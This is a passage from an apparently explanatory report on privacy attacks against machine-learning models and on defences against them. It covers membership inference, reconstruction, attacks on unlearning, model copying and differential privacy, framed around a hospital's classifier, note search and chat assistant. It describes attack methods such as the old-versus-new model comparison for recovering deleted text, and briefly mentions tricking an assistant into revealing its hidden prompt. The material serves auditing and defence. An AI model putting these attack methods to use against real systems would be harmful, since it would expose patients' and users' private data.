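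Auditors can use the same inequality to check a developer's claim. They train a model many times with and without a chosen record and attack each version. If the attack detects the record in 5% of the models trained with it and in 0.1% of those trained without it, then ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9, and a claim of ε = 2 is false. These checks are useful because the proof applies only to code that implements the algorithm correctly. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined the internals of 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affected the promised guarantees.

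### Reconstruction, and attacks at large ε

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, show that a similar limit applies to reconstruction. Their attacker already knows every other training record and is trying to work out the last one, or one field of it:

chance of success ≤ e^ε · (chance of success without the model) + δ

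At ε = 8, differential privacy keeps an attacker's one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret from rising above about 0.3%, provided δ is much smaller than 0.3%. But if the attacker has already narrowed a diagnosis down to two equally likely possibilities, ε = 8 hardly limits them. A guarantee that is useless against membership inference can therefore still protect a long account number or the text of a letter.

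The pair (ε, δ) is also a crude summary of privacy risk. Kulynych and colleagues get tighter limits on that risk by using the full curve of true and false positive rates that a training algorithm allows an attacker. The state-level data from the 2020 US census has ε = 10.6. By a standard calculation, the release could raise an attacker's chance of correctly guessing a person's attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Their method lowers that limit to 52 points. In one text classification task, it also let them use less noise at the same level of risk, which raised classification accuracy from 52% to 70%.

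Real attacks usually do much worse than these limits allow, because the proof assumes that the attacker knows everything except the target record and sees every noisy gradient. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) gave an attacker both advantages. Their attack began to reconstruct handwritten digits well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and CIFAR-10 images only at an ε between 1,000 and 10,000. An attacker with only the finished model did far worse. Success rates also varied between training settings with the same ε, so a developer can't judge the risk of reconstruction from ε alone.

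Membership attacks sometimes work at ε = 8. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model and attacked it with RMIA, using one reference model fine-tuned on similar data. Without privacy protection, the average AUC was 0.98 or higher. At ε = 8, it was 0.73 for text unlike the model's original training data and 0.78 for text like it. A simpler attack that used the original model for comparison barely beat chance.

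The benchmark reports average RMIA AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1, but the privacy guarantee allows at most about 0.525, so these figures should be read with caution. Either the code didn't provide the promised privacy or the scores reflect something besides membership. One possible cause is that Marek and colleagues report the best result from a range of attack settings.

### What counts as one record

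A differential privacy guarantee protects one unit of data, which the developer defines. For VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially not learned a private fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

If the hospital fine-tunes its chat assistant with ε = 2 and treats each letter as a unit, the guarantee for a patient with four letters weakens to ε = 8, because each letter can multiply the odds by e². Patients with the most letters, often the sickest, would get the least protection. Sinha and McKenna recommend making the user the unit wherever the data clearly belong to particular users. The hospital would then treat everything about one patient as a single record, which requires more noise or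 a cap on the number of letters per patient. Facts that appear in several patients' letters, such as a hereditary disease in a family, would still be less protected.

Differential privacy in training doesn't protect a question typed to the assistant or a note stored in the search tool, because neither passes through the training algorithm. It also doesn't stop a rival from copying the model, because it adds noise during training and the finished model still gives informative answers. By design, it leaves general patterns intact, including the link between warfarin dose and genes.

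### Testing the defence against four attacks

ML-Doctor, which compared four attacks on the same image classifiers, also tested DP-SGD. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for the simplest network with and without DP-SGD.

| Dataset | ε | Model's accuracy | Membership inference accuracy | Model inversion accuracy | Agreement of stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.4 | 90.3% → 83.0% | 55.9% → 50.0% | 58.6% → 52.0% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
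| UTKFace | 9.6 | 81.8% → 69.8% | 62.6% → 50.0% | 91.2% → 81.4% | 90.7% → 84.5% |
| CelebA | 5.1 | 70.6% → 65.4% | 64.5% → 50.0% | 69.3% → 64.0% | 80.3% → 90.3% |
| STL10 | 8.8 | 51.6% → 34.7% | 77.4% → 50.1% | 35.3% → 20.9% | 66.3% → 50.1% |

Differentially private training reduced membership inference to random guessing, although values of ε this large guarantee very little. These results are averages, so they could hide a few exposed records. The other attacks mostly became only somewhat less accurate. On CelebA, the stolen copy agreed with the target model more often than it had without the protection, perhaps because the protected model was less overfitted. Inversion and extraction weakened most on STL10, where the model itself had lost a third of its accuracy.

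Liu and colleagues also tested knowledge distillation as a defence. The owner trains a smaller model to imitate the original and deploys the smaller one, hoping it retains less about individual records. On UTKFace, this reduced the model's accuracy by about one percentage point and the success of membership inference from 64.2% to 58.1%. It did not reliably weaken the other three attacks.

### The cost for language models

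VaultGemma, a model with only a billion parameters, shows how much computing it can take to apply differential privacy from the start of training. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in 10 billion. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, or roughly 53 trillion tokens in total. Sinha and McKenna found that, for a given amount of computing, private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual.

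The report compares VaultGemma with two models of similar size that had no such protection:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (2025) | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google equates the gap with about five years of progress, but part of it comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from differential privacy. When Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, the model completed none of them, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had some detectable memorisation.

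Newer evidence suggests that benchmark scores understate the cost. In September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, reported that private models invent more facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on given topics. For AI topics that were new to the model, the share of its claims that the real article supported was:

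| Model | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning brought no measurable benefit. The privately fine-tuned models wrote false statements rather than leaving out what they hadn't learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise flattens the model's probabilities, which makes wrong words more likely, and that a model has to be trained on a fact several times before it learns it. VaultGemma also made more factual errors than related models trained without this protection. Private fine-tuning did not seem to damage the knowledge GPT-J already had.

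Most organisations would apply differential privacy only in fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Google has done this internally with models of several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software library. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026) presented the method at a security conference in June to companies that want to train on their own data. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so it won't remove a patient's details if they were already in the original training set.

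### Cheaper measures

Removing duplicates makes memorised text harder to extract, and it is useful even when a model is trained with differential privacy. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a passage that appeared seven times, the guarantee would weaken from ε = 2 to ε = 14. Removing duplicates does not protect a rare record that appears only once, and a search for exact copies would miss a paragraph that a doctor had pasted from an earlier letter and lightly edited.

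In their 2026 re-examination of LiRA, Jebreel and Sánchez found that regularisation (measures against overfitting) made models more accurate and harder to attack. They also found that LiRA's success closely followed the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records. A developer can measure that ratio in minutes without running an attack. But the ratio is an average, and the medical audit by Knolle and colleagues found highly exposed patients despite such precautions.

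Leaving a sensitive field out of the training data stops the model from repeating it. This is the right approach for details such as phone numbers, which the hospital's assistant has no reason to learn. It works less well for information that other data reveal. Liu and colleagues note that a model trained to estimate age from photographs may also learn to recognise race. Removing a diagnosis field also doesn't hide the diagnosis if membership in the training data would reveal it.

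### Unlearning

A patient may ask the hospital to delete their data after the hospital has used it to train a model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without those records. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, which takes less compute but does not guarantee that the information is gone.

Even exact unlearning can expose the deleted data to someone who has access to both versions of the model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, exploit the difference between them. Where p is the old model's probability for the next word and p′ is the new model's, the attacker favours words with a high value of

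log p′ + w · (log p − log p′)

With w = 2, this is the same as ranking words by p² / p′. Suppose the text so far is the start of a deleted patient's letter, and the next word is the diagnosis:

| Next word | Old model | New model | p² / p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "asthma" | 40% | 40% | 0.4 |
| "lymphoma" | 30% | 5% | 1.8 |

The old model alone would have suggested asthma, but comparing the two models suggests lymphoma, because that word became much less likely when the letter was removed.

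Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often the attack produced the rest. On one benchmark, with the small model Phi-1.5, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time using only the model from after the deletion, 10.1% using only the one from before, and 22.4% using both. With the larger Llama 2 7B, using both raised the success rate from 38.4% to 43.8%. The number of passages deleted at once made little difference, so handling deletion requests in batches wouldn't help much.

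*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that such comparisons are unrealistic because owners usually delete the old model. This objection is fair for a hosted service, although an attacker could have saved the old model's probabilities in advance. It doesn't apply to a model that people have downloaded. The paper also describes a way to infer, without the old model, which class of data an owner removed.

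*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning can make other people's records that remain in the training data easier to identify, and *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found the same for attackers who can query both the old and new models. Unlearning is still worth doing, since someone who sees only the new model learns far less about the deleted data. Differential privacy would also weaken the comparison attack, because the old model would have retained little about the deleted record.

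### Proof or testing

Researchers disagree about whether a developer needs a formal guarantee. Domingo-Ferrer thinks the risk is often too small to justify one. He notes that differential privacy, at settings that give meaningful privacy, can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and he cites a study in which well-tuned regularisation gave a better balance of privacy, accuracy and cost. An earlier study concluded that only differential privacy prevented memorisation, after testing whether an attacker could recover random sequences planted in the training data. Domingo-Ferrer considers this test too pessimistic because random sequences are outliers.

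An attack's average success rate can hide how much a model leaks about outliers, the records most in need of protection. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five published defences without formal guarantees on CIFAR-10. They adapted a membership inference attack to each defence and measured its success on 500 planted examples, such as deliberately mislabelled images, that were as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. Earlier tests had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. DP-SGD, tuned to be about as accurate as the five defences, protected the planted examples better than any of them.

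The winning version of DP-SGD added so little noise that its guarantee was meaningless, so its success doesn't settle the argument in favour of proofs. (Above about 91% accuracy on this dataset, ε can exceed 100 million.) Aerni and colleagues recommend it as an empirical defence, based on tests. Their results show that regularisation or any other unproven method needs testing on the most exposed records, and that clipping and a little noise can help even without a meaningful guarantee.

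A test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. That matters most for a model whose weights are public, since the owner can't recall it when someone invents a better attack. The hospital could retrain or withdraw a model it hosts itself, so it has more reason to accept a well-tested model without a proof. Jebreel and Sánchez consider the differential privacy guarantee meaningful only when ε ≤ 1. With only a few thousand letters, an assistant fine-tuned under so strict a limit might learn almost nothing from them, and the hospital would do better to leave the letters out of training.

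## Combining defences in one organisation

An organisation with several kinds of secret needs several defences, because each defence has no effect on some attacks. In the table, a strong defence works even if the attacker knows about it. A partial defence makes the attack less accurate or more expensive, and a harmful one makes the attack easier. Adversarial training trains a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it resists evasion.

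| Defence | Extraction | Membership inference | Inversion of training data | Inversion of users' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores or bare labels | Partial: labels alone meant 50 times as many queries for simple models | Partial: one query per record becomes many | Partial: a later attack recovers faces from labels | Partial: hides token probabilities, not stored embeddings |
| No explanations | Partial: 1,000 queries instead of 10 for one digit model | Partial: removes an extra signal | Partial: attackers can build their own | Partial: old reports can still leak |
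| Summaries instead of reasoning traces | Partial: students often learn less | None: the tests use probabilities | Partial: hides memorised passwords in the trace | Partial: hides private details the trace repeats |
| Account checks, limits and monitoring | Partial: resellers spread queries over many accounts | Partial: can catch label-only attacks, misses single queries | Partial: strongly memorised text takes few attempts | None: a thief works offline |
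| Differential privacy, ε of 1 or less | None: answers stay informative | Strong: proven limit for each record | Strong: proven limit, except for easily guessed fields | None: inputs skip training |
| Differential privacy, ε around 8 | None: one copy even improved | Partial: average attacks weaken, but the guarantee is nearly empty | Partial: protects long secrets better than short ones | None: inputs skip training |
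| Measures against overfitting | Harmful: less overfitted models were easier to copy | Partial: some patients stay exposed | Partial: less memorised, but sometimes clearer class images | None: inputs skip training |
| Removing duplicates | None: abilities remain | Partial: repeated text is easier to detect | Partial: repeated text is easier to extract | None: inputs skip training |
| Planted watermarks | Partial: may reveal a copy, can't prevent it | Harmful (conjecture): similar planted data raised the risk | Harmful (conjecture): same reason | None: they mark only the model |
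| Adversarial training | Harmful: copies often matched more closely | Harmful: training records stand out more | Harmful: gradients give clearer images | None: stored inputs don't change |
| Noise on embeddings | None: the model doesn't change | None: the model doesn't change | None: the model doesn't change | Partial: trained denoisers undo much of it |
| Encryption and access rules | None: the rival has a valid account | None: the query is permitted | None: the query is permitted | Strong: stolen embeddings are unreadable without the key |

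No defence in the table is strong against extraction. Owners can mostly just make copying harder for a rival with a valid account. Some of the ratings also rest on few experiments. For example, the "harmful" rating for measures against overfitting comes from 20 image classifiers trained on four datasets.

### Why defences interfere

A defence can fail because it covers only one of a service's outputs. MemGuard slightly alters a model's confidence scores to confuse membership tests, but it does not alter explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test against MemGuard in which an attacker who also used explanations still reached an AUC between 0.872 and 0.885.

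Other conflicts arise inside the model, where a defence against one risk can raise or lower another. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) reviewed these side effects in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, and they conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie most of them. To predict a side effect, they look for a factor that links the defence to the attack. Adversarial training, for instance, widens the difference between a model's behaviour on training records and on other records. A larger difference makes membership inference more effective, so adversarial training should raise that risk, and experiments confirm that it does. Differential privacy narrows the difference and lowers the risk.

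These factors sometimes have opposite effects, though. Differential privacy also moves training records closer to the decision boundary, where they are easier to identify. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan settle such cases by judging which factor matters most, so their method is better for suggesting what to test than for replacing the test. They also list the effect of differential privacy on extraction as unexplored, although ML-Doctor had measured it and found effects in both directions.

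Some defences have side effects that matter to a hospital. Removing outliers from the training data helps against planted examples, but the retrained model memorises other records and exposes those instead. So the hospital can't fix a bad audit result by deleting its most exposed patients and training again. Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups, who are often also the most exposed, so the same patients could get more privacy but worse diagnoses.

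### Checking a pair of defences

Testing every combination is expensive. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a quick check called DEF\CON, which takes two defences in the order in which the developer applies them:

1. Do both act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. Does the second defence change the whole model or dataset? If so, it will probably overwrite the first, and the two conflict. If not, they are compatible.
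3. Does the first defence exploit a weakness, as a watermark exploits a model's tendency to memorise planted examples? If not, the two are compatible.
4. Does the second defence remove that weakness? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

Suppose the hospital wants to watermark its X-ray classifier and also train it with differential privacy. The two defences act at different stages, so the check moves to step 3. They conflict because the watermark depends on the model memorising a few odd examples, and differential privacy suppresses that memorisation.

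Another kind of watermark is compatible because it is added after training. It falsifies a small share of the answers so that a copy learns the planted errors. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, that share was 0.2%. At that rate, the hospital would get two deliberately wrong readings in every 1,000 X-rays, which rules the method out. A fingerprint such as dataset inference leaves the model unchanged and passes the check, but it might wrongly identify another hospital's model as a copy if the two hospitals have similar patients. The sensible choice is probably to keep the privacy protection and rely on contracts and account records to guard against copying.

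DEF\CON was right about seven of eight combinations that earlier studies had tested and 27 of 30 new ones. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on compatible and conflicting pairs, was 90% on the first set and 81% on the second. The simpler rule that defences at different stages never conflict scored 40% and 36%. The 90% is weaker evidence than the 81% because Duddu and colleagues had refined the procedure on earlier work. All three errors on the new combinations were dangerous ones, because DEF\CON passed pairs that conflicted and so missed three of the eight real conflicts. Adjusting the settings resolved one of the three and raised the score to 86%. The experiments used two small image datasets, so a combination that passes is worth trying but still needs testing before release.

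*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) provides a free software library that runs attacks and defences on the same model. Its attacks include LiRA, class-level inversion, attribute inference, property inference and an extraction attack. It has no test for memorised passages or for inverting embeddings, so the hospital could use it to test the classifier but would need other software for the search tool and the assistant.

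Waheed and colleagues used the library to measure how adversarial training affects extraction. On a set of face photographs, stronger adversarial training raised the stolen copy's agreement with the original from 88% to nearly 100%. But the original also got worse, and among the answers on which both models agreed, the share that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. This side effect is therefore less alarming than the agreement figure suggests, because the attacker gets a more faithful copy of a worse model.

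### The hospital's threats in order

The right combination depends on who can reach each service. Suppose the hospital group also sells access to its classifier.

| Service | Who may query it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | The group's doctors and paying partner clinics | The model; facts about training patients |
| Notes search | Doctors, for patients in their care | Names and diagnoses in the stored notes |
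| Chat assistant | All clinical staff | Letters from fine-tuning; letters it looks up; staff questions |

An organisation can start its list of threats from the work of Kiribuchi and colleagues, who match eleven types of attack to the NIST taxonomy and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that many security teams already use. They found that ATLAS lacked attribute inference and property inference, so a team working from it alone could overlook both.

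A reasonable ranking for this hospital, by likely harm and by how easily someone could carry out the attack, is:

1. **Theft of the embedding store.** One stolen file could reveal diagnoses for every patient with a stored note, and the thief can work on it at leisure.
2. **Leaks through the assistant.** Any member of staff can ask it questions, and a memorised or wrongly retrieved letter comes out in plain words.
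3. **Membership inference against the classifier.** The attacker needs the patient's X-ray, which limits who can try. This would move up the list if every training patient had the same disease.
4. **Copying the classifier.** The loss is commercial, and only partner clinics have the opportunity.

Class-level inversion of the classifier comes last, because it would not identify anyone. The order would differ for a company whose main asset is its model.

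### Settings for each service

For the classifier, the hospital can return a diagnosis and a score rounded to the nearest 5%. Its own doctors also need explanations to catch errors, but partner clinics could do without them or receive less precise ones. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations cut membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Stolen explanation reports can also leak information, so each one belongs in the patient's record, under the same access rules and with a deletion date.

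A limit of 300 scans a day would suit a busy partner clinic, but it would not prevent the clinic from making a rough copy of the model like the one Gong and colleagues made with 5,000 queries. The clinic could send that many in 17 days. The contract should therefore forbid using the model's answers to train another model, and the hospital should check that each clinic's scans look like a normal mix of patients for a clinic.

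In training, the hospital can start from a pre-trained network and use standard measures against overfitting. According to the matrix, this may make the model slightly easier to copy, which is acceptable here because the threat ranking puts patients' privacy above the model's commercial value. Adversarial training is not worth its side effects unless the hospital has reason to expect doctored X-rays. If an audit still finds highly exposed patients, the next step is to use DP-SGD with a little noise and compare diagnostic accuracy for small groups before and after.

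The search tool needs protection where its notes and embeddings are stored. The hospital should run the embedding model on its own servers, never export the embeddings, and check a doctor's permissions before returning a note. When it deletes a note, it must also delete its embedding.

For the assistant, the most effective change is to stop fine-tuning on patients' letters. It can instead look up the relevant letter when someone asks a question, provided it retrieves only letters that person is already allowed to read. A user who tricks the assistant into revealing its hidden prompt then learns nothing new about patients. The hospital can also delete a letter from a database immediately, whereas removing it from a model's weights requires retraining.

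If the hospital still wants the assistant to learn its house style, it could use invented letters. If it needs real letters, it should remove duplicates, treat each patient as the unit of privacy and train with differential privacy. When Waheed and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, differential privacy lowered its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. They had 67,349 short examples and an easy task, so a model trained on a few thousand letters would probably do worse.

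### A query log full of patient data

These choices create a new conflict, because the queries the hospital logs to catch a clinic copying the classifier are patients' X-rays. At 300 scans a day, a log kept for a year would hold about 110,000 images from each clinic, most showing people who have never been the hospital's patients.

The hospital can avoid most of this by keeping only what the comparison needs:

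1. When a scan arrives, measure how much it differs from that clinic's recent scans and record the number.
2. Delete the scan after seven days, so that the log holds about 2,100 images per clinic instead of 110,000.
3. Keep the measurements, times and account names for a year.
4. Encrypt the seven-day store with its own key, and require two people to approve any manual search of it.

The drawback is that investigators can't go back to the images if they become suspicious months later. They would still see if a clinic always used its full quota, or if its scans differed from each other by oddly regular amounts.

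The assistant doesn't need a log of this kind. Outsiders can't access the assistant, so the hospital has little reason to keep staff questions to detect copying. The hospital does need a record of who retrieved which letter, but that record need not contain the question or the answer.

### Audits before release

In an audit, the hospital runs the attacks on its own models before anyone else does. For the classifier, the main test is LiRA, which the hospital can run better than an outsider because it holds the training data. It should use the full attack, even though the offline version takes less computation. When Waheed and colleagues attacked a deliberately overfitted model, the full attack reached an AUC of 0.64, while the offline version scored 0.49, no better than guessing, so an auditor who ran only the offline version would have missed the leak.

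If an attack flags none of n non-members, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 non-members, even if the attack flags none of them. Oksuz and colleagues also recommend reporting how leakage varies between records instead of a single average. For the hospital, that means measuring leakage for the most exposed patients and for each demographic group, using attacks that draw on everything the interface returns (scores and explanations together).

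The hospital can run the letter-completion test described earlier on the assistant. It doesn't need to test the embedding store, since it should treat embeddings as text regardless of the result. A trial inversion on invented notes is still useful for convincing colleagues who doubt that this is necessary.

The hospital should write down what counts as failing the audit before it sees the results, or pressure to meet a deadline may determine whether the model passes. It also has to repeat the audit after every retraining, because even a new random seed can change which patients the model exposes.

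### What encryption and secure hardware protect

If the hospital encrypts the embedding store and keeps the key on a separate system, someone who copies the file can't read it. Encryption also protects the model's weights if backups are stolen, and traffic between a clinic and the server if it is intercepted.

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while it is being used, because a server has to decrypt the weights and the question to calculate an answer. Secure hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, reduces this exposure by keeping part of the memory encrypted and isolated, so that even the administrator of a rented machine can't normally read it. It also produces a signed record of which software is running, which the customer can check before sending any data. This would protect the assistant's prompts and hidden states from a cloud host. Researchers have broken several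 such designs, often with physical access to the machine, so the hospital should still choose its host with care.

Neither measure protects the information in an authorised answer. If the assistant reproduces a memorised letter, the letter is encrypted in transit, but the person who asked can still read it. A rival with a valid account can likewise read every answer it receives.

### Duties under European law

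If the hospital group operates in the European Union, two sets of rules affect these choices. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks specific to AI, including confidentiality attacks, data poisoning and evasion. The Act doesn't prescribe particular techniques.

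This duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* places medical devices in the second group. The classifier would have until August 2028, assuming it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. An assistant that only drafts letters is probably not high-risk, but one that sorted emergency patients by urgency would be, and the duty would apply to it from December 2027.

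The duty may also narrow before it takes effect, because the amended EU AI Act allows the European Commission to limit Article 15 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers the notes, the embeddings and the logs. Whether it also covers a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of someone extracting training patients' data directly from it and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is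 reasonably likely to use.

Regulators decide this case by case, and the opinion sets no numerical threshold. It lists evidence they may ask for, including tests of resistance to membership inference, inversion and the regurgitation of training data, so a release audit can also serve as legal evidence. A classifier that resists LiRA even for its most exposed patients might qualify as anonymous. It would be hard to show that an assistant fine-tuned on real letters without differential privacy is anonymous, so the hospital should assume that the GDPR applies to the assistant's weights and that sharing the model counts as sharing patients' data.

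### Responding to a suspected leak

Suppose a nurse reports that the assistant has described a patient she has never treated, with a name and a diagnosis. The hospital should save the exchange, suspend the feature and search its records for the text. There are three likely explanations:

| Where the text turns up | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| In a letter the system retrieved | The permission check failed | Fix the check and look for other wrongly retrieved letters |
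| Only in the fine-tuning letters | The model memorised it | Withdraw the model, retrain without real letters and audit again |
| Nowhere | The model probably invented it | Confirm that no such patient exists, then correct any record that used the answer |

In the first two cases, the hospital has disclosed a patient's data to someone with no right to see it. Under the GDPR, the hospital must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the patient. An investigation can easily take longer than three days, so the plan should name who decides whether to notify and how much evidence they need.

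The hospital needs a broader response if someone steals its embedding store. If the thief may also have the key, the hospital should notify people as though the notes themselves had been stolen. Switching to a new embedding model won't help, because the thief can still use the old embeddings.

If the hospital suspects that a clinic has copied the classifier, it should preserve the account records before suspending the account, since the seven-day store may hold the only images that show a pattern. It can then compare the suspect model's mistakes with its own. When both models were trained on similar patients, shared errors suggest copying but do not prove it, so the hospital's case would rest mainly on the contract and the query records.
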